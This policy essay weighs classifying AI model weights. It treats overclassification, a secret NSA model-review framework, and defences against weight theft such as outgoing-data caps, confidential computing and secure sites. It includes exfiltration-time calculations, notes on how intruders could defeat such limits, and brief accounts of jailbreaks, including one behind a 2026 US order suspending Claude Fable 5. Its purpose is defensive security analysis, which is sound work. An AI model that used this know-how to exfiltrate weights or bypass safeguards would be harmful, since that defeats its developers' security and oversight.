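A government that classified AI weights would have to distinguish them from the rest of a laboratory's work, and American officials have a long record of classifying too much. Overclassification means classifying information that doesn't need it, or classifying information at too high a level or for too long. People usually object to it because it hides the government's work from the public, but it can also make the real secrets easier to steal.

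### Why officials classify too much

An official may lose his clearance or his job if a sensitive document he left unmarked gets out, but he normally faces no penalty for marking a harmless one Secret. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, lists fear of repercussions among the causes of overclassification, along with how easy it is to classify a document and the lack of reward for challenging a bad decision.

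A higher marking can also benefit the office that applies it. Unredacted's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013) quotes a 1976 CIA study, which found that offices published reports at the highest classification level because this gave them more status. One office routinely added codeword material to its reports so that a small press would print them the same day, a day or so sooner than the ordinary printing shop.

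Most classification markings are copied from earlier ones. An original classifier first decides that information is secret, and anyone with a clearance who later quotes or summarises it has to carry the marking over, so one bad original decision can spread through thousands of documents. In fiscal year 2024, 19 agencies reported only 1,661 original classifiers, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). By contrast, in the 1990s about three million officials and contractors could classify information, either originally or by carrying over a marking.

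Agencies write guides that tell staff what to mark as classified. The oversight office, part of the National Archives, found defects in eight of the nine guides it examined. At one agency, none of the employees whom inspectors interviewed knew that the guide existed.

### How much the government overclassifies

The figure of three million comes from a commission on government secrecy that Congress set up under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its 1997 *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* estimated that officials made 3.6 million classification decisions in 1995, just under 400,000 of them at Top Secret. infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016) gives a much smaller figure of 53,425 for fiscal year 2015, but that counts only original decisions. The oversight office suspended collection of classification statistics for 2018, so recent trends are hard to establish.

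The cost of classification is also uncertain. *Secrecy Conceals Some Classification Costs* (Aftergood, 2009) reported a total of $9.85 billion for government and industry in 2008. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) pointed out that such totals exclude the CIA and the large Pentagon intelligence agencies, whose costs are classified. Agencies told the Information Security Oversight Office that they had spent $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The office couldn't tell whether spending had changed that much or whether agencies had counted it differently.

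Most estimates of how much material is overclassified come from officials looking back on papers they had handled. William Florence, a retired Air Force classification official, told Congress in 1971 that the Defense Department could safely release at least 99.5 per cent of its classified documents. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, thought that only about 10 per cent of classification protected legitimate secrets. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, estimated that about half of classified material was overclassified. That year Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret.

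None of the four drew a random sample, and each had seen different documents. Kean was reading about a plot that had already succeeded, so much of his material had probably lost its sensitivity. The estimates are good evidence that insiders think the problem is large, but they can't establish how large it is.

In 2024 the oversight office's inspectors reviewed 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors in 34 per cent of them. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the 34 per cent isn't an overclassification rate either. A better study would have several experts classify randomly chosen documents without seeing the original markings. The experts would still disagree sometimes, because they would have to predict what harm a disclosure might do.

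### Clearances, leaks and missed warnings

If officials mark routine reports Secret, everyone who needs those reports for work needs a clearance. In 2019 more than 4.2 million Americans held one, about 1.4 million of them at Top Secret, according to Hathaway (2021). Overclassification is only one reason for these numbers, since many military jobs require a clearance regardless of what the holder reads. But every unnecessary clearance takes up investigators' time and adds another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

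Staff may also stop taking the markings seriously. The Moynihan Commission recalled Justice Potter Stewart's warning, in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, that when everything is secret, nothing is. It added that, by the time of its report, loyal officials were leaking classified information almost routinely to win policy disputes. These leaks don't clearly support the warning, because an official who leaks to win an argument might do so even if every marking were accurate. The effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared how carefully staff treat real secrets in offices that classify a lot and in offices that classify little.

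The best-documented harm is that warnings don't reach the people who could act on them. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the 11 September hijackers, had an American visa, but it did not have him put on a watchlist until August 2001. The 9/11 Commission found that agencies punished improper sharing and rarely rewarded any sharing, and that nobody was held responsible for the long-term harm caused by overclassification. The Commission also blamed poor management and confusion over legal rules, so less secrecy alone might not have stopped the plot.

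Some of the 9/11 Commission's records are still secret, against its wishes. They include 17 interview transcripts and a 7,000-word summary of what intelligence agencies had told the president about al-Qaeda, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

After 2001 the agencies tried to fix the sharing problem by opening their networks to more cleared people, which later helped Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira leak classified documents. If officials had classified less, they could have sent most warnings over ordinary channels and kept the remaining secrets on networks few people could use. The Moynihan Commission had recommended something similar in 1997, arguing that the government could protect its secrets better if it had fewer.

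### From weights to research methods

Classifying only the weights would avoid much of this trouble. An outside researcher learns almost nothing from reading a terabyte of numbers, so hiding them hardly limits public debate. Also classifying evaluations (tests of what a model can do), safety findings and research methods would hide what outsiders need to judge whether a laboratory's defences are good enough.

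| What officials classify | Who would need a clearance | Who could check the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | People who can copy or move the files | Outside testers, using a dummy file |
| Also evaluations | Staff who test models for dangerous abilities | Outside testers, but without knowing how much protection the model needs |
| Also safety findings | Safety researchers, and colleagues they consult elsewhere | Mainly cleared testers, where the model's own behaviour could help a thief |
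| Also research methods | Most of the technical staff | Mainly cleared testers |

Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain kind of prompt makes a model reveal passwords for the system it runs on. If the government classifies only model weights, he can warn every laboratory that day. If it also classifies safety findings, he may first have to find out who at each laboratory holds the right clearance, and a small developer may have nobody who does.

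In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs advised armies to assume that the enemy knew how their cipher system worked and to keep only the key secret. Outsiders can then attack the design and report its flaws. By analogy, a laboratory would hide the weights and login details but let others study the rest. The analogy is imperfect, because a data centre has thousands of parts that could have flaws, and a detailed plan of them would help a thief. Laboratories will therefore keep some details private under any rule, but if those details are not classified, they can show them to chosen experts who lack clearances.

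Cleared reviewers can miss things that others find. In 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let officials with legal authority decode them. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher in secret. The government let five outside cryptographers examine the cipher, and they found no serious weakness. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, experimented with a related device and showed that users could defeat the feature that let officials listen in. He could find the flaw without seeing the classified part because it was in the system around the cipher.

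### The framework nobody may read

The United States has begun to classify some AI evaluations, but not model weights. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to these models.

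In the order, Trump called the measuring process classified, but not the framework, which the White House kept confidential after finishing it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. The secrecy now covers much more than the tests, though it isn't clear whether officials formally classified the framework or just declined to release it.

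A columnist for the news site Semafor defends part of this secrecy. He thinks the tests mainly give the government a head start on new abilities to attack and defend computer networks, which any government would want to keep private. He also thinks the system is less developed than critics imagine, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. Officials could add that publishing a test would let developers train models to score well on it and show adversaries which attacks the NSA worries about.

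These arguments support hiding test questions and detailed results, but not hiding from developers which kinds of ability trigger a review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government may review powerful models before release. She points to export controls, under which officials have long published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping their assessment methods classified. She would classify specific technical findings but publish how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the government decided.

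A public threshold can be crude. De Mooy notes that several laws and bills set theirs by the amount of computing used in training, commonly 10²⁶ operations, and that further training that takes little computing can make a model more dangerous without pushing it over the threshold. She would therefore use such a number only to decide which models to examine more closely.

Secrecy about the framework could affect how well companies guard their weights, even though the tests concern what models can do. A laboratory needs to know how dangerous its model is to decide how much to spend on protecting it. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the large companies probably learn something, but smaller ones may not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely missing from the preview, and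 that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the tests are any good. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review of his company's Astra model "productive", according to CBS News, but he has reasons to stay on good terms with the reviewers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. It suggests bringing in government-funded research centres that already have secure buildings. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, so they would be fairly independent of developers, though less so of the agencies that fund them.

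Auditors hired by AI companies may provide some outside checking. On 3 December 2026, companies that had signed a separate White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Unless those auditors hold clearances, they will have trouble comparing their findings with the NSA's.

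### Whether a narrow category stays narrow

Advocates of classification can accept most of these objections and still ask for a small, strictly guarded category. A committee of the National Academies recommended this approach to the Energy Department, calling it "high fences around narrow areas". For AI, officials could list by name the protected weight files and the people allowed to access them, and leave everything else unclassified.

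The nuclear category of Restricted Data has been broader than this from the start, because Congress treated such information as "born secret". In 1954 Congress added a second category, Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. Officials have released a great deal over the decades, including much of the science behind civilian reactors, but the committee wanted the department to classify as little as possible and to reverse the presumption of secrecy.

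The strict rules didn't always protect the most sensitive information in the category either. In 1999 American intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained design information about several modern US warheads, partly by spying. It isn't known whether a smaller category would have prevented this.

Special access programmes add limits on who may see particular classified projects. One covered the F-117 stealth aircraft, whose design apparently stayed secret until the government unveiled the plane. But the success of such programmes encouraged officials to create more. The Public Interest Declassification Board describes a sharp increase from the 1980s, and by the mid-1990s the government had at least nine extra categories of protection on top of the three basic levels. The Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification* reports that the number of special access programmes had fallen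 by 1997.

*The Practical Perils of Overclassification*, written by a former insider for The Bulwark, explains that agencies create more restricted programmes because so many people already hold Top Secret clearances. He found some of these programmes worthwhile but turned down access to others because they weren't worth the trouble. If his experience is typical, overclassification at one level leads officials to add another, which can fill up in the same way.

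Weights are easier to identify than the ideas in both precedents. Officials can compare digital fingerprints to check whether a file is on the list, while two experts may disagree about whether a paragraph reveals how a bomb works. Overclassification would begin with related material. Cautious staff might mark every modified copy of the model as classified, then its test records, then the security team's emails about it, and nobody would be fired for marking too much.

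A law could require someone outside the requesting agency to approve each of these additions. The Moynihan Commission proposed other limits on classification in general, including a ten-year expiry unless the agency assessed the current risk and renewed the secrecy. About twenty years later, a witness told Congress that the government had never adopted most of the commission's recommendations, according to Unredacted. Ten years would be far too long for most weights. Their classification could instead lapse after a year or two unless officials renewed it, and the company could keep protecting the file as a trade secret.

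## Whether classified weights can serve millions of users

Classifying even a few weight files would create a practical problem. Governments normally keep their most sensitive files on isolated networks that only cleared people may use, but a company that sells a model's answers loads the weights into thousands of machines that exchange data with the internet.

### One file in thousands of machines

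A language model generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, chips combine the text so far, in numerical form, with the weights. The weights have to stay in the chips' fast memory, because fetching them from a disk for each token would make the service far too slow.

If each chip has 150 gigabytes of memory free for weights, a one-terabyte model needs seven chips working together as one machine. If each group of seven can answer 200 people at once, and a million people are waiting for answers at a busy moment, the company needs 5,000 copies of the weights on 35,000 chips. These figures are invented, but a popular service does need many copies, usually in several data centres.

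Technicians have to repair the machines that hold these copies, and many of the buildings belong to a cloud provider with its own staff. If the weights were classified, the government would have to approve each site and clear everyone who could get at the files. That would be slow and expensive, but possible. Cutting the machines off from public networks would end the service. Intelligence agencies already run classified networks for large numbers of cleared staff, so the main obstacle is the connection to the public rather than the number of users.

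### The o3 weights at Los Alamos

The best-documented attempt to put a commercial model on a classified government network began in January 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes an agreement under which the company would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

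On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved to the classified network earlier that year and was running OpenAI's o3. Scientists were to use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) confirms the arrangement, but neither account explains how the weights got onto the classified network.

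Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases that held the weights. According to Vox, the supercomputer, Venado, moved to the secure network in August, so the weights apparently spent about three months on it while scientists were still using it for more open research.

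OpenAI had released o3 to paying customers in April, so a thief who couldn't get into Los Alamos could still try to steal the same weights from the commercial service. Suppose he has a 20 per cent chance of success there and an independent 2 per cent chance at Los Alamos. His chance of getting at least one copy is 21.6 per cent, and perfect security at Los Alamos would lower it only to 20 per cent.

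The isolation protected the laboratory's own secrets much better than it protected OpenAI's. Scientists could put nuclear data into the model without sending it to the company. If they trained their copy further on secret data, that copy would contain information the public version lacked, and guarding it would make much more sense.

Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised how fast people came to depend on the model. But moving Venado to the secure network cut off several research projects, a major reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less secret science. OpenAI also can't update an isolated copy over the internet, so each new model needs another delivery.

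The weapons laboratories could also become more attractive to spies if frontier models were developed there. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that an intruder looking for commercial AI secrets might also find information related to nuclear work. Hosting a copy of a model that the public can already use adds little to this danger, but hosting an unreleased model could add a lot.

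### Limits on outgoing data

A company that can't isolate its machines can still limit how much data leaves them. Such limits are attractive because the defender doesn't have to guess the method of attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text with language models, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an intruder can't have sent out more than 10 gigabytes of weights, whatever flaw he used to get in.

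A tight enough limit on outgoing data would delay a thief for months, but the company has to send its customers' answers out of the same building. A thousand words of English take up about six kilobytes, so sending a thousand words a day to each of 200 million people means sending 1.2 terabytes daily, more than a one-terabyte weight file.

| Limit on outgoing data | Data that can leave in a day | Time to copy out one terabyte | People who could receive 1,000 words a day |
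|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 108 terabytes | 13 minutes | 18 billion |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.08 terabytes | 22 hours | 180 million |
| 1 megabit a second | 10.8 gigabytes | 93 days | 1.8 million |

These figures leave out pictures, sound and the extra data that networks add to each message, all of which would require a looser limit. No limit in the table would both allow service to 200 million people and delay a thief for months.

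The copying times assume that the thief uses the whole connection, which would leave customers without answers and alert the company within minutes. A thief who takes only 1 per cent of the 1.2 terabytes a day needs 83 days. Even a fairly loose limit can therefore slow him down, if somebody is watching for unusual traffic.

Text generally compresses much more than weights do, so a company could compress its answers and set a tighter limit on outgoing data without turning customers away. If the answers shrank to a tenth of their size, a thief who took 1 per cent of the traffic would need more than two years to steal the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that thieves may be able to compress weights more than defenders expect, and recommends also limiting transfers inside the data centre.

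*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one. The weaker model writes the text that customers see and asks the stronger model short questions, which it can answer with only a few bits. If each request used ten yes-or-no answers, a billion requests a day would release 1.25 gigabytes from the stronger model, so releasing a terabyte would take 800 days. This limit lowers the quality of what customers get, because ten yes-or-no answers can't contain a long program that only the stronger model could have written.

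Another rule allows a message out only if it answers an incoming request. An intruder then can't have the server send files directly to his own computer. He needs an outside accomplice who poses as a customer, so *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining this rule with customer identity checks and traffic monitoring.

Software can enforce all these limits, but an intruder with administrator access may be able to change the software. A separate device on the outgoing line that counts the data and blocks any more after a fixed amount is harder to defeat, because changing it requires a visit to the building. The company must still get each new model to all its data centres. It can open a faster connection, which a thief could try to exploit, or send the model on guarded disks, as OpenAI apparently did for Los Alamos.

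None of this requires a classification order. Anthropic already limits outgoing data, and the government could test such devices for any laboratory that asked.

### Encrypted processing

Ordinary encryption protects a weight file in storage or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing narrows that gap by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except in a protected part of the hardware, where the calculation takes place.

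Before a company sends such a machine the decryption key, the machine must send the company a signed report of the software it is running. The company withholds the key if it doesn't recognise the software. An employee of the cloud provider who controlled the rest of the server would then see only encrypted data. This would help defend against administrators with as much access as Edward Snowden had.

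The protected hardware has had flaws. In 2018 researchers showed they could read secrets from the protected areas of Intel processors, and Intel issued fixes. People who can attach equipment to a machine can attack it in other ways too, so guards and locked buildings still matter.

The approved software may also contain a flaw that lets an intruder take control of it. Because the software must be able to use the weights and send out answers, the intruder might be able to send out the weights instead. Encrypted processing therefore works best when combined with a limit on outgoing data. Some methods can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but they are far too slow to run a frontier model for the public.

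A government could help a great deal by looking for flaws in the chips and reporting them to the manufacturers. But intelligence agencies have a reason to keep some of them secret, because they can use them against other countries.

### Secure sites for unreleased models

A company could keep each new model at a secure site and move it to ordinary data centres only when it goes on sale. Until then, only staff and a few testers use it, so it doesn't need to be accessible to the public. CSIS counts unreleased weights among the most valuable targets for a rival short of computing power.

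Limits on outgoing data are also much less disruptive at such a site. If 1,000 researchers each take out a megabyte of code and results a day, one gigabyte leaves daily. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take nearly three years to leave, and the company could feasibly inspect what went out. The researchers would still lose time whenever they wanted to bring in outside software or ask a colleague elsewhere for help.

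The protection a company gains depends on how long it holds the model back. Suppose it finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and anyone can download an equally good one from October. For nine months, a stolen copy would be better than any model the thief could download, but the secure site would protect the weights for only the first three.

A model that never went on sale could stay in the secure site for its whole useful life. A company might choose this for a model that automated AI research, the kind whose theft Leopold Aschenbrenner fears most. Classification would do the least commercial damage in this case, because there would be no customers to lose. But the company would give up the income from selling the model, and might have to release a weaker one to pay for the work.

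### Distillation and a six-month lead

A rival can copy some of what a model does without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. The rival's model learns most about the subjects covered by the questions. The rival still needs a capable model to start with, and may miss abilities it never thought to ask about.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer averaged a thousand words, the answers would total about 96 gigabytes, less than a tenth the size of a one-terabyte weight file. All of that data would have left Anthropic's data centres as ordinary answers to customers.

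A SCIF can't prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers it gets from the service. A limit on outgoing data can't separate those answers from the ones other customers receive. The company has to watch its customers by checking identities and looking for accounts that ask suspiciously broad sets of questions. Strong protection for the weights may make distillation more common, because a rival who can't steal them has more reason to distill the model.

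Frontier weights also provide only a short lead. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and many of these open-weight models come from China. Andrew Lohn estimated in 2026 that Chinese models were about six months behind the American leaders. If that gap holds, a thief gains about six months by stealing a model on the day of its release, and about three by stealing it three months later.

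A strict limit on outgoing data may be enough if it slows theft sufficiently, even if it can't prevent it. At one megabit a second, copying a one-terabyte file would take about three months, or half of a six-month lead, and copying a two-terabyte file would take the full six months.

There are reasons not to rely on this. The six-month estimate is for general ability, and a model's lead in one dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software, could last longer. Chinese companies could stop publishing their weights. The gap may also be short partly because of distillation or undiscovered thefts, in which case better protection would lengthen it. And if Aschenbrenner is right about automated research, six months could matter more than several years have so far.

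### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government tried to restrict who could use a frontier model that Anthropic was already selling to the general public as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic was also offering a smaller group Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

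Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026).

Checking passports at login would not have excluded every foreign user, because many businesses build a model into their own software, which sends it requests automatically. The foreign employees or contractors of such a business may use the model without dealing with Anthropic. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the business may have to control their access itself. The firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

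In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that the letter gave no specific reason, but that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak that mostly consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The order was not a response to a theft of weights. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same as Fable 5, and that withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people was disproportionate.

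Other testers had been more worried about the safeguards. Three days before the order, a member of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would defeat the safeguards across a wide range of requests. It wasn't clear whether this influenced the government. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), a jailbreak report from Amazon had alarmed the Commerce Department.

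The government let Anthropic bring back Mythos 5 for some users in late June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July under what Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls a "fragile truce".

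Classification would normally allow even fewer people to have access than the June order did, because most Americans don't have a clearance. But the order restricted use of the model, while a classification order could be limited to the weights. Officials could then declare the model's answers unclassified, much as intelligence agencies issue unclassified warnings based on secret reports. Agencies check each warning before releasing it, though, and nobody could check hundreds of millions of answers a day by hand.

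Officials would therefore have to decide in advance whether a model's answers could reveal too much. Distillation would make that decision harder, because a rival can rebuild part of a model from answers that are individually harmless. If officials classified the answers as well, the company could serve only cleared customers. It would face the same problem as in June, and would probably have to switch the model off for everyone until it could tell which customers held a clearance.
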